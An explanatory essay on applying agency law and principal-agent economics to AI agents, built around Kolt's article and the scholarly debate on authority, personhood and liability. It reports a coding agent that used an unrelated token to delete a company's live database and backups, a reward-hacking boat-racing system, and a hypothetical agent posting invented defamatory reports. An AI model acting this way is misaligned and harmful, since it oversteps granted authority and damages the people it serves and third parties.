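# Governing autonomous AI agents with agency law

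## What are AI agents, agency law and the principal-agent problem?

An AI agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out a task of many steps, using software tools, with little human involvement. A person only has to give it a goal, such as booking a trip or running an online shop. People have long delegated work to other people in much the same way, and both law and economics address what can go wrong. Agency law is the part of the common law (the judge-made law of England, the United States and other English-speaking countries) that applies when one person acts on behalf of another. In economics, the principal-agent problem arises when the person doing the work has knowledge and interests that the person who wants it done does not share.

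*Governing AI Agents* (2026), a Notre Dame Law Review article by the legal scholar Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, applies both agency law and the principal-agent problem to AI agents. Kolt presents it as the first article to do so. Because "agent" can mean software or a person, it helps to call the software an "AI agent" and to use "legal agent" for a person or organisation that has agreed to act for another and under the other's control.

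### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is built around a language model, the kind of system that underlies chatbots. On its own, a model takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, known as scaffolding, that runs it in a loop. The scaffolding gives the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far. The model produces the next step, such as a request to search a website. The scaffolding performs that step, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished, or a person or preset limit stops it.

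Kolt sorts the scaffolding into planning, memory and tool use. Planning means breaking a large task into smaller ones, often by having the model reason step by step before it acts. Memory is storage outside the model, such as a vector database, which finds stored passages with similar meanings so the agent can recover a fact from much earlier in a long job. Tools are other programs and websites, which the agent reaches through application programming interfaces, the channels by which one program calls another. With tools, an agent can query a search engine, read a company's private files, or use a customer's login details to make a payment. Tools also create risks that chatbots don't pose. Kolt observes that an agent can run an online phishing campaign rather than just explain how to run one.

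Kolt describes the technology as it stood in early 2025. An early example was AutoGPT, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Users could tell it to do market research, build websites, order food or create further agents to help, but it was unreliable and needed the user's consent for some actions. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. It typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries or book flights. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI agents pose new governance challenges* reports that, at about that time, three quarters of the 67 agents in a public index specialised in general computer use or software engineering. Kolt thought that no agent could yet arrange a whole overseas holiday unaided, from choosing the destination to getting the visa. Agents have since become far more capable, and such judgments are out of date, but the loop of model, memory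 and tools still describes how agents work.

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed testing machine ability by giving an AI system $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. Kolt treats this test as a legal puzzle. The instruction specifies a sum and a rough deadline but leaves almost everything else open, including which platform the agent may use, what it may sell and to whom, how it may market its goods, how often it must report back, and whether it may hire help. A human manager would fill these gaps using common sense, trade custom and some fear of the consequences, but the user of an AI agent has to rely on the software to fill them acceptably.

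### Principal, agent and third party

Agency law covers the relationship between two people, a principal and an agent, and how it affects third parties. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) summarises US agency law and carries great weight with courts, but does not bind them. Section 1.01 defines the relationship by mutual assent. The principal shows assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. Both must assent, so a volunteer who starts selling a neighbour's furniture without asking is not an agent, and neither is someone who ignores a request to sell it.

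To have control, according to the Restatement's commentary, a principal must be able throughout the relationship to assess the agent's performance, give instructions, and end the relationship by revoking the agent's authority. The principal need not direct every move. An owner who leaves a manager alone for a month still has control in this sense, as long as the owner can telephone and end the arrangement. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) applies this passage of the commentary to software.

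The third party is anyone outside the relationship with whom the agent deals. A summary of US and English agency law on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) defines an agent partly by the power to affect the principal's legal relations, which include those with third parties. When a legal agent signs a contract within that power, the contract binds the principal and the third party, and the agent is ordinarily not a party to it. Otherwise delegation would be of little use, since the principal would have to sign everything in person. Authority is also so important in agency law because somebody has to bear the loss when the agent signs something the principal never wanted.

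Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has *actual authority* when, at the moment of acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes the act, based on what the principal has conveyed to the agent through words or conduct. This authority extends to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objective. In an example from the teaching text Open Casebook, Adam agrees to auction Paul's hand-painted figurines, and nobody mentions accepting bids. Adam may still accept them, because an auctioneer can hardly sell anything without doing so.

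*Apparent authority* comes from what the principal has led the third party to believe. Suppose Paul advertises the sale with Adam as auctioneer, then privately tells Adam to take nothing under $50. Adam sells a figurine for $40 to a bidder who doesn't know about the limit. Adam had no actual authority to do this, but Paul's advertisement gave the bidder reason to believe that Adam could accept the bid. Paul must therefore honour the sale and take up the matter with Adam afterwards. Apparent authority can also outlast the agency relationship. If Paul dismisses Adam and tells no one, a buyer who has no reason to suspect the dismissal can still hold Paul to a sale Adam makes.

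A *fiduciary duty* is a duty to act loyally for someone else's benefit, and every legal agent owes one to the principal in all matters connected with the agency. Adam breaches this duty if he takes $100 from a dealer to close the bidding early, even if the price was fair. He also breaches it if he secretly buys the best figurine through a friend. Paul can consent to such conduct, but only if Adam acts in good faith and first discloses the facts that would reasonably affect Paul's judgment.

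With the $1 million instruction, the user is the principal, and the suppliers, customers and retail platform are third parties. The AI agent has Adam's role, although whether software can legally be an agent is a separate and disputed question.

### The economics of delegation

Lawyers ask who owes what to whom once somebody has delegated a task, while economists are more interested in what the delegation costs. Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave the principal-agent problem its classic form in *Theory of the Firm*, where they define an agency relationship as a contract by which one or more people engage another to perform a service for them and give that person some power to decide. If both sides look after their own welfare, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always do what is best for the principal.

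Three costs follow. *Monitoring costs* are what the principal spends to keep the agent in line. Jensen and Meckling use the term broadly, so that it takes in budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes as well as watching. *Bonding costs* are what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct, or to make sure that the principal gets compensation for bad conduct. *Residual loss* is the harm to the principal from the decisions that still diverge from the principal's interests after both have taken these precautions. Agency costs are the sum:

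agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

In an invented example, a shop owner hires a manager and pays an accountant $5,000 a year to check the books. The manager pays $2,000 for a bond that reimburses the owner in case of theft. The manager still closes early on slow days and buys stock from friends, which costs the owner $8,000. Together, these agency costs come to $15,000. The owner could reduce the $8,000 loss by checking more, but this is worth doing only while an extra dollar of checking saves more than a dollar of loss. Some loss will therefore usually remain even under a sensible arrangement, so no scheme of control should be judged against an agent that never departs from the principal's wishes.

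In the $1 million task, a spending cap on the agent's account is a monitoring device in Jensen and Meckling's sense, and so is a rule that a person must approve every order above $5,000. Bonding is harder to apply because an AI agent has no money of its own to pledge. Any guarantee has to come from the developer that built it, the deployer that offers it, or an insurer.

Agency costs stem from *information asymmetry*, which means that the agent knows things about its ability or conduct that the principal does not. Kolt distinguishes the problems this causes before the principal chooses an agent from those it causes afterwards. Before the choice, it can lead to *adverse selection*. If employers cannot tell good job candidates from bad and offer everyone an average wage, the best candidates look elsewhere and the pool gets worse. After the choice, it can lead to *moral hazard*, the risk that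 an agent acts against the principal's interests because the principal cannot fully observe its conduct. For example, a salaried travelling salesman can spend the afternoon in a café and blame the market for poor sales.

AI agents raise both difficulties in some form. A buyer may find it hard to tell in advance whether a general-purpose assistant can handle a specialised business task. Later, the buyer may see that the shop made a profit but not know whether it did so by misleading customers. It is less clear whether the word "hazard" fits, since the salesman in the café wants an easy afternoon and the software may have no such motive. The principal lacks the same information in either case, but the remedy may differ.

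The English judge Lord Herschell complained in 1897 that "no word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'", and economists and lawyers still use it differently. Jensen and Meckling treat the relationship between a corporation's stockholders and its manager as a pure case of agency. The Restatement, as Kolt points out, denies that shareholders and directors have a relationship of "true agency", because its defining characteristics are missing. Jensen and Meckling also find agency costs wherever people cooperate, even in the writing of their own paper, where neither was the other's principal. Economists require only effort on another's behalf and interests that may diverge, whereas lawyers require assent, a right of control and a duty of loyalty. The legal relationship also carries a power to bind the principal, which plays no part in the economic definition. Computer scientists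 use the word even more loosely, and a leading AI textbook, which Kolt quotes, describes an agent as "just something that acts".

So calling a program an "agent" in the computing sense does not establish its legal position. The economic analysis of the principal-agent problem applies more easily to such programs because it does not depend on whether anyone has consented.

### Alignment as a delegation problem

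The alignment problem, as AI researchers call it, is the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Its similarity to delegation was visible before economists had a theory of agency costs. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) considered machines that learn, such as checkers programs that could already beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training. He concluded that machines could escape their makers' effective control without any ill will, simply by being fast and by reaching their results through steps that nobody was following.

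Wiener's argument has two parts. First, when two parties that are foreign to each other work towards a common purpose, and one has told the other only part of that purpose, the results will disappoint. Second, people correct a bad course of action by noticing it and stepping in, and they can do neither if the machine finishes first. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may fill the warehouse with unsaleable bottles and bankrupt its owner before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener warned that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt in time needs to be certain beforehand that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire" and not just something that resembles it.

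Wiener also compared the machine to a slave, whose owner wants intelligence and complete obedience but cannot have both. Anyone who hires an expert faces a milder version of this problem, because the client lacks the judgment that makes the expert useful and so cannot fully check the work.

Nearly sixty years later, a computer scientist and a legal scholar made the parallel explicit in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018). The paper starts from an ideal that economists call the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would align agent and principal perfectly, but nobody can write one. Even a contract for "100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" leaves out what both sides would have said about a hurricane that destroys the crop, or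 about rotten peas.

The counterpart in machine learning is the reward function, a rule that assigns a value to each action in each situation and that developers use to train a system by trial and error. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game. The system found that it could score highly by circling among the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, and that they arise for much the same reasons as gaps in contracts:

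| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every contingency | Designers cannot either, and side effects surprise them |
| Thinking and drafting cost money | So do design and engineering |
| A court could not verify some facts, or nobody can describe them exactly | Nobody yet knows how to make a system learn some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate once they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward later |
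| The parties expect a court to settle what they left open | Designers leave some gaps for a third party to fill |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the objection that an AI system seems unable to be disloyal, because it has only the goal its designers gave it, whereas a human agent arrives with interests of their own. They reply that the system's goal is the reward as written, which may differ from what the designers meant. When the two differ, the system earns a high reward at the designers' expense. This has the structure of a conflict of interest, even if no one would describe the boat program as selfish. They call such systems "weakly strategic" and reserve "strongly strategic" for hypothetical ones that would manipulate people or rewrite their own reward.

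The reply seems sound as far as it goes. It traces the problem to the gap between instruction and intention rather than to greed, which matters for everything borrowed from agency theory. As Kolt notes, the analysis predates the current way of building agents. Users now mostly give an AI agent its task in ordinary words rather than writing a reward function. But an instruction like "make $1 million" is at least as incomplete as a contract for peas, and the developer has also shaped the underlying model through training, which has gaps the user never sees.

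Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's more original point is that people can live with incomplete contracts because courts, customs and shared norms supply the missing terms. Hardly anyone needs to write "except in a hurricane" into a contract. They therefore propose research on AI systems that can use the same legal and social structure to work out what an instruction leaves unsaid. Agency law is a large part of that structure. Its duty of loyalty, for example, spares a principal from listing every way an agent might exploit a loophole. Their paper does not discuss agency law, however, and Kolt sets out to fill that gap.

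### Kolt's argument

Kolt posted the article in April 2024 and revised it in February 2025, well before the law review published the final version. Kolt argues that AI agents reproduce four familiar problems of delegation. Users have too little *information* about what an agent can do and what it has done. Instructions leave the agent's *authority* unclear. An agent may fail in *loyalty*, for example by using a customer's confidential data to benefit the company that built it. It may also pass work on to human or artificial subagents that the user never chose, a problem of *delegation*. Kolt doubts that three standard remedies will work well on software. Profit shares and similar incentives have little effect on a program that isn't motivated by money. Human monitoring cannot keep up with the speed and scale of machines. Enforcement by dismissal, fines or disgrace may be costly or may deter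 nothing. Kolt therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure based on three principles. *Inclusivity* means that agents should serve a broader set of social interests than those of the immediate user. *Visibility* requires ways to see what agents are doing, such as agent identifiers, activity logs and better access for auditors. *Liability* should fall on developers, deployers and users according to their ability to prevent harm and their resources to repair it.

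Kolt uses agency law to analyze AI agents but does not argue that courts should apply it to software as it stands. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), which also analyzes AI agents through agency law, criticizes Kolt for not drawing on that law for concrete technical ways to reach the stated ideals. The criticism is largely fair, since the identifiers and logs that Kolt recommends come from computer scientists and owe little to agency doctrine. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that Kolt and others in the debate rely heavily on the common law and leave out civil law, the code-based tradition of most of continental Europe, along with international, religious and customary law. People who deal with someone's AI agent outside the United States may therefore be subject to rules that appear in no American Restatement.

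The legal scholar Eliza Mik, who reviewed Kolt's article favorably for the online journal Jotwell in November 2025, wonders whether "badly defined objectives", "sloppy prompts" and "bad programming" would be more accurate terms than "loyalty" and "conflicts of interest". The choice of terms may not matter much for the economic half of Kolt's framework, since an incomplete instruction causes harm under either description, but it matters more for the legal half. Kolt holds that AI agents are actors and no longer just tools, and Mik replies that Kolt never quite explains when a tool becomes an actor, or whether autonomy is a matter of degree.

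## Does the law treat an AI agent as an agent?

Under the American Restatement, an AI agent is not a legal agent. A legal agent must be a "person", which § 1.04(5) defines to include human beings, organisations, governments and any other entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. Comment e to that section states that "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" in the common-law sense, and that "at present" programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", meaning tools. If a shop owner's AI agent orders stock, the order is therefore the owner's own act, just as it would be if a spreadsheet reordered automatically.

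Kolt calls this the apparent consensus but points to two weaknesses. The comment's words "at present", written in 2006, suggest that better technology could lead to a different rule. The comment also relies on a single article from 2000, although other scholars had been arguing the opposite since the early 1990s. John Fischer, for example, proposed in 1997 that the law should treat a computer like a human agent when a business uses it as one.

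### What software lacks

Software does not meet the legal definition of an agent, mainly because it lacks legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. People and companies have this capacity, and the assent that § 1.01 requires depends on it. A program that outputs "I'll take care of that" therefore takes on no obligation.

A legal agent is also liable for its mistakes. It owes the principal compensation if it breaches a duty, and it is personally liable if it injures a third party, even when following the principal's orders. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, infers that an agent must have assets of its own. That is a little too strong, since an employee with no assets is still a legal agent. Assets are better understood as what allows the person who suffered the loss to collect compensation. An AI agent has no assets and, unlike the employee, no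 future wages to collect from.

The position seems to be much the same in other common-law countries. Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland compares the agency law of the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States, drawing on the English treatise *Bowstead and Reynolds on Agency* as well as the Restatement. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), McCullagh concludes that "AI agent" is a functional label with no legal accuracy. Without legal personality, an AI system cannot give assent, take on fiduciary obligations, hold property or serve as a trustee. The comparison gives this conclusion broader support than one comment in an American text, but it still depends on AI systems lacking legal personality, which a legislature could in principle confer.

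### DeMott's case for the tool

Deborah DeMott of Duke University, who was the sole Reporter, or chief drafter, of the 2006 Restatement, gives the same answer in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). Mik's enthusiastic review quotes the article's description of agentic AI as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". On DeMott's account, the system is the common-law agent of neither, and its ability to work for long periods without supervision makes it a more complicated tool but does not change its legal status.

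DeMott nevertheless thinks parts of agency law may be useful. Apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" when someone presents a "non-person tool" to the public. A customer cannot see the instructions a business gave its software or tell whether the software is following them. A business that presented the software to the public would then have trouble escaping a bargain by arguing that it never programmed the software to offer one.

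Mik objects that apparent authority adds nothing if the software is a tool, because its user is already responsible for what it does. The doctrine also requires the third party to believe that the agent and the principal are separate parties. Mik doubts that anyone who deals with a shopping bot on Amazon's website thinks of the bot and Amazon as separate, and notes that the Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website. The doctrine would fit even less well where the software works unseen in the background, or where two AI agents deal with each other.

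The second objection is persuasive for a company's own website. It is weaker for a personal assistant that emails a plumber on behalf of a named homeowner, because the plumber can see that something other than the homeowner is writing and has to decide whether to trust the assistant. The first objection holds only if the law makes users answerable for everything their tools do, including things no user could have expected.

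DeMott's larger worry is that borrowing selected pieces of agency law as an analogy risks "unmooring legal terminology from the doctrinal specifics that anchor its meaning". The pieces belong together because a principal accepts being bound by an agent's acts partly in return for the agent's loyalty and liability for breaching it. A court that still binds the principal but drops the agent's liability has made a new rule with an old name, and later courts may read more into the name than the first court intended. DeMott's own use of apparent authority carries some of this risk.

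### Would a user know what the software knows?

Imputed knowledge is a good test of that warning. Agency law treats a principal as knowing facts that the agent knows, if they are material to the agent's duties. Suppose a delivery firm sends an employee to buy a used van, and the employee reads an inspection report that mentions a cracked axle. If the firm buys the van and later sues the seller for concealing the defect, it cannot plead ignorance, even if the employee never passed the report on. Without this rule, a business could claim ignorance of anything it left to others to read.

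Now suppose an AI agent buys the van. If the software is a legal agent, the law treats the firm as having known about the axle. If it is a tool, the report is closer to an unopened letter in the firm's filing cabinet, and the firm's position depends on whether somebody should have looked at it. The classification can therefore change who wins, and here the user does worse if the software counts as an agent.

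Mik considers several answers to how much the user would be taken to know, from information that the system processed or merely had available to facts that it inferred, or perhaps could reasonably have inferred. An inspection report that the AI agent opened during the task should appear in its activity log, and a court could treat the report much like one on an employee's desk. But nobody at the firm could have known about a remark on faulty axles somewhere in the text on which the developer trained the model, and such information is hard to extract from a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers might be even worse off than users if the law made them principals too, because one model can serve millions of customers, and its developer could face the argument that it knew what all of them had told the model.

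DeMott sees some merit in imputation, which could "simplify litigation" and reduce the legal effects of the software's opacity. A claimant would no longer have to prove what particular people inside a company knew. Mik is wary because the doctrine developed around human memory and because lawyers could argue endlessly over whether software "knows" anything. A court could limit imputation to material that the AI agent received or retrieved during the task, which would keep most of the benefit. But imputation from human agents has no such limit, so this too would be a new rule, even if courts still called it imputation.

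### The case for applying agency law

The comparison with tools is weak in one respect. An ordinary tool does not choose how to do its job, so the law on tools gives courts no guidance on things that do. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), argues that agency law is well prepared for them. In a passage that Kolt quotes, Scherer points out that the doctrine already assumes that agents are intelligent, have varying amounts of discretion, and will depart from the principal's expectations, sometimes by doing the opposite of what the principal said.

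Kolt regards *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), by Samir Chopra and Laurence White, as the most comprehensive treatment of the subject. Chopra and White suggest that courts could treat AI systems as "constructive agents", meaning agents for legal purposes even though they do not meet the ordinary definition. Courts could do this without first deciding whether software is a person. Kolt also draws on the book for a possible compromise between the two camps, which is that agency may be a matter of degree and the case for applying the doctrine grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

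Agency law also has a practical attraction. If an AI agent is a tool, each order it places is the user's own act, however bizarre. Under agency law, the user's liability depends on what the user authorised and what the supplier had reason to believe, so the user can be released from an order for 40,000 rubber ducks that no sensible supplier would have taken at face value.

In a recent version of the argument, *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) treats AI systems as "non-personal agents", whose conduct the law can attribute to identifiable human principals through agency and related doctrines. However, many legal rules depend on intention, which software may not have. Gervais and Nay answer that courts have never had direct access to anyone's mind. Judges infer intention from behaviour, impute it to companies and occasionally invent it, depending on what the rule is for. A court could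 likewise treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another, without deciding whether the system has a mind. Gervais and Nay believe that this approach serves the practical purposes of legal personhood without implying that AI systems have any moral standing.

Other scholars think the resulting doctrine would be agency in name only. Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that if the law gave bots actual authority, nobody would recognise the relationship as one of principal and agent. Shawn Bayern argued twenty years later that agency law "needlessly complicates" the response to unexpected behaviour by algorithms. Simon Chesterman's *We, the Robots?* (2021), which Kolt also quotes, makes the most damaging objection, that agency "ceases to be useful at precisely the point where" the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble. A principal is not liable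 for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, and those are the acts people most fear from a highly autonomous system.

An AI agent given the $1 million instruction might open a toy shop and, without the user's authorisation, flood a competitor's page with invented reports of injured children. Apparent authority would not help the competitor, who never dealt with the AI agent or relied on its appearing to have authority. If a human manager had written the reports, the competitor could sue the manager and perhaps also the employer under vicarious liability, which makes one person liable for another's wrong. The competitor cannot sue the software in the manager's place. Chesterman objects that agency law presumes a responsible agent, and here there isn't one. If the software is only a tool, the competitor can at least sue the user directly, though it may still have to prove that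 the user was careless.

Chesterman's objection also undermines the compromise based on degrees of autonomy. Greater autonomy does make software more like a human agent, as Chopra and White say, but it also makes unauthorised acts more likely, and agency law by itself leaves the victims of those acts with nobody to sue. The resemblance is a reason to think about AI agents in terms of authority, but a poor reason to excuse users from liability whenever their software exceeds it. Supporters of agency law could add a rule making the user or deployer liable for unauthorised acts as well, but authority would then matter much less, and Bayern could fairly ask why anyone had to consider it. Gervais and Nay face less difficulty because they do not rely on agency alone and use it mainly to attribute conduct to people, although they too need to say where attribution ends.

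### Agency law as a lens

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that AI agents whose actions have real consequences will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, however the law classifies them. People therefore need a vocabulary for this conduct even if no court ever calls the software an agent. Kolt takes that vocabulary from agency law, using it as an "analytic lens", and expressly declines to address personhood.

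Kolt cites precedents for using agency law as a lens. In 2003, Jill Fisch and Hillary Sale proposed a "quasi-agency" approach to securities analysts for thinking about how the law should regulate them. Lyman Johnson and David Millon used the fiduciary duties of agents to bring some order to the law on corporate officers, but said they did not want to import agency principles uncritically. Similarly, one can ask whether an AI travel assistant had authority to buy a non-refundable ticket, and whose interests it served in picking the airline, without believing that the assistant owes anybody a duty.

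*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, by Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, takes a similar but more technical approach. Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a specification for engineers, listing harms to avoid and goals to meet, and reject applying it directly. Engineers can meet the specification by means that would make no sense for a human employee. Desai and Riedl also worry that calling software a representative of humans helps people who want to argue that it has become conscious or generally intelligent.

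Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, are more sceptical of the analogy itself. They grant that it is natural, because agency doctrine developed to govern open-ended tasks, commitments to third parties and divided control among humans, and AI agents involve all three. But the law assumes one principal and one agent, and treats even a long chain of delegation as a series of such pairs. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the one that runs it, the developer that built software around it and the user who typed the request. The user has no contract with most of these companies and cannot inspect or change what they did. Cheong and colleagues also argue that AI agents cannot meet a fiduciary's duties, and that the threat of liability cannot discipline something with no money, reputation or freedom to lose.

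*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the same paper, argues that these structural differences "make a transplant misleading". It gives examples of how hard it can be to tell who fills which role. Someone who asks a chatbot to look up cheap flights has no agent, since the chatbot does nothing that affects a third party. Someone who asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to book a flight is at best the third party, because the software acts for the airline. An author who hires LitAI, a fictitious firm whose AI agents pitch manuscripts to publishers, has a legal agent, but that agent is LitAI rather than its AI agents.

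The paper argues that the software cannot be LitAI's subagent, an agent appointed by another agent, either. A subagent must be personally liable to the author and must put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's. The software has nothing to pay with, and it gives the developer's instructions priority over the user's for reasons of safety and security. The only arrangement left is for LitAI to be the agent and take full responsibility for its software.

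This criticism is a bigger problem for courts that would apply the doctrine than for Kolt, whose article is largely about where human remedies fail on software. Some of the shortcomings Cheong and colleagues list, such as unreliable performance, may fade as the technology improves, but the missing assets and divided control will not fade in the same way. The point about control does apply to Kolt's approach. A reader who looks for a principal and an agent sees the user and the software, and may overlook the company behind the software, which has money, interests of its own and the legal capacity to make promises. The earlier version criticizes how providers stay out of view, "indirectly protected". Anyone who uses agency law to think about AI agents should therefore start by asking which company or person would be the legal agent if the software were left out of the description.

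### Would personhood solve the problem?

If software can't be a legal agent because it lacks personhood, a legislature could grant it personhood. The debate about this goes back to Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), which considered the very different questions of whether an AI system could serve as a trustee and whether it could claim constitutional rights. A company can own property and be held liable for harm without being able to vote or feel pain, and some scholars now favour a similar kind of personhood for AI systems, partly to give them incentives to behave safely. A drawback is that AI systems with property rights could legally accumulate resources and power.

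Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Rajagopalan cites two thousand years of law recognising non-human persons, including the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body), corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments known as waqfs and, more recently, rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents reverse this arrangement because they act without any legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human in charge.

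Rajagopalan then sorts AI agents into three groups. In the first, one firm builds and deploys the agent. In the second, the developer and deployer are separate but known. In the third, neither can be identified. Agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability all fail in the third group, at different points, because there is no responsible party to pursue. Personhood would give the claimant a defendant to name, but no representative to answer the lawsuit, no assets to pay a judgment and no way to make the activity stop. Rajagopalan instead proposes a system drawn from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and road vehicles, with six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's life and the power to suspend it.

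The argument that legal personhood alone would not be enough is convincing. A legislature could attach a human representative and compulsory insurance to personhood, as company law attaches directors to companies. But most of the benefit would come from the representative and the insurance, and a legislature can require both without making the software a person. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that an AI system with legal personhood would still be a poor legal agent, because its loyalty would remain divided among the parties that control it.

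Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Utah's law, which took effect on 1 May 2024, forbids courts, the legislature and other governmental entities to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) reproduces the text, which lists AI alongside bodies of water, weather, plants and nonhuman animals. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on such bills, explains that the early ones were largely a reaction to campaigns for the legal rights of rivers and other natural objects, and that legislators have increasingly aimed at AI itself only since 2025. Idaho, North Dakota and Tennessee have passed similar laws, and legislators in eight more states have considered them.

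One motive for these measures is the fear that companies will blame their software for accidents. Another is opposition to giving AI rights. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* quotes Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, as saying that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of these measures has an expiry date or provides for review as the science develops. It also reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, in a case still pending in June 2026.

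Under Utah's law, a court cannot make an AI system a legal agent by first recognising it as a person, even if the words "at present" leave room for this elsewhere. The law defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of any other person. It does not appear to stop a court from attributing an AI agent's acts to its user, as Gervais and Nay propose, because attribution gives the software neither rights nor obligations. It may be a greater obstacle to the idea, described in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, of AI systems as "legal actors" that have duties without being persons, because the definition covers obligations as well as rights.

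## When is someone bound by what their AI agent does?

When an AI agent orders goods that its user did not want, someone has to pay, whether or not the AI is legally an agent. With a human agent, courts start from what the principal's instructions allowed, so the outcome depends a good deal on how the agent should have read them.

### Reading an instruction

Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, actual authority covers incidental acts, such as accepting bids at an auction, but the agent must first interpret the instruction itself. An agent who knows what the principal meant by a phrase must follow that meaning. An agent who doesn't know must read it as a reasonable person in the same position would, in light of the context and the duty to act for the principal's benefit. An office assistant told to "order the usual" may therefore buy twelve cheese sandwiches if the assistant knows that is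 what the boss always means.

An agent has to interpret its instructions when it acts. According to the Restatement's commentary, which Kolt quotes, even an agent with detailed and clear instructions "must decide what to do at the time the agent takes action". For example, an instruction in May to sell off a shop's umbrellas at half price may not cover a sale in a wet June, when every other shop has run out. Kolt also cites DeMott's earlier point that a principal may leave gaps in the instructions on purpose because the agent has better training. A reasonable interpretation can sometimes even depart from the principal's explicit words.

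These rules settle quite a lot about what a human manager may do when told to make $1 million in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The manager may open a seller's account on a large platform and pay for ordinary advertising, because both are incidental to the objective. The $100,000 reads naturally as a ceiling, so a manager who borrowed another $50,000 to buy stock would exceed it. A five-year warehouse lease is probably outside the manager's authority too, because the user spoke of a few months. Inventing customer reviews is clearly outside it, because the Restatement's commentary treats serious legal consequences for the principal as a reason to doubt that the principal authorised an act. The instruction doesn't show whether the manager may sell hunting knives or trade under the user's own name, so a sensible manager would probably ask.

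### The cost of asking

Agency law sometimes requires a legal agent to seek clarification. Kolt suggests that developers could encourage similar behaviour in software by training "humble" agents that remain uncertain about what their principal wants. The idea comes from computer scientists including Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In their formal model, the machine and the person share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does. Answers from the person therefore help the machine score well, but they would not help a machine designed to treat the goal as already known.

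However, a principal who has to answer every question might as well do the job, and Kolt notes that clarification can eat up the value of delegating. If the answer would remove the risk of error, a simple rule of thumb is:

ask when p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the user doesn't want the planned action, L is the loss if they don't, and c is the cost of interrupting them. Suppose an interruption costs $3 of the user's time. A $40 box of packing tape with a 5% chance of being the wrong size has an expected loss of $2, so the agent should buy it without asking. A $20,000 order of hunting knives with the same chance of being unwanted has an expected loss of $1,000, so the agent should ask first.

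The software has to estimate p, and it will not ask if its estimate is far too low. Asking also becomes less effective as the number of questions grows, because someone who gets sixty approval requests a day may well start approving them unread. L is easier to judge from outside, so a deployer can require approval for any large or irreversible step, whatever the software's estimate of the risk.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

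Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law whom Kolt quotes, points out that a fiduciary can use delegated power for more purposes than the principal allows. A cleaner with a master key can open the director's office but has no permission to read the files. An AI agent's power likewise depends on the tools and credentials it can access, which may go well beyond what its task requires.

On 24 April 2026, this difference harmed PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In his first-hand account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane writes that a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. According to a summary on bubbles.town, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when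 it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting live data and carried out the deletion in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. According to the AI Incident Database, Railway later helped to recover the data and improve its safeguards.

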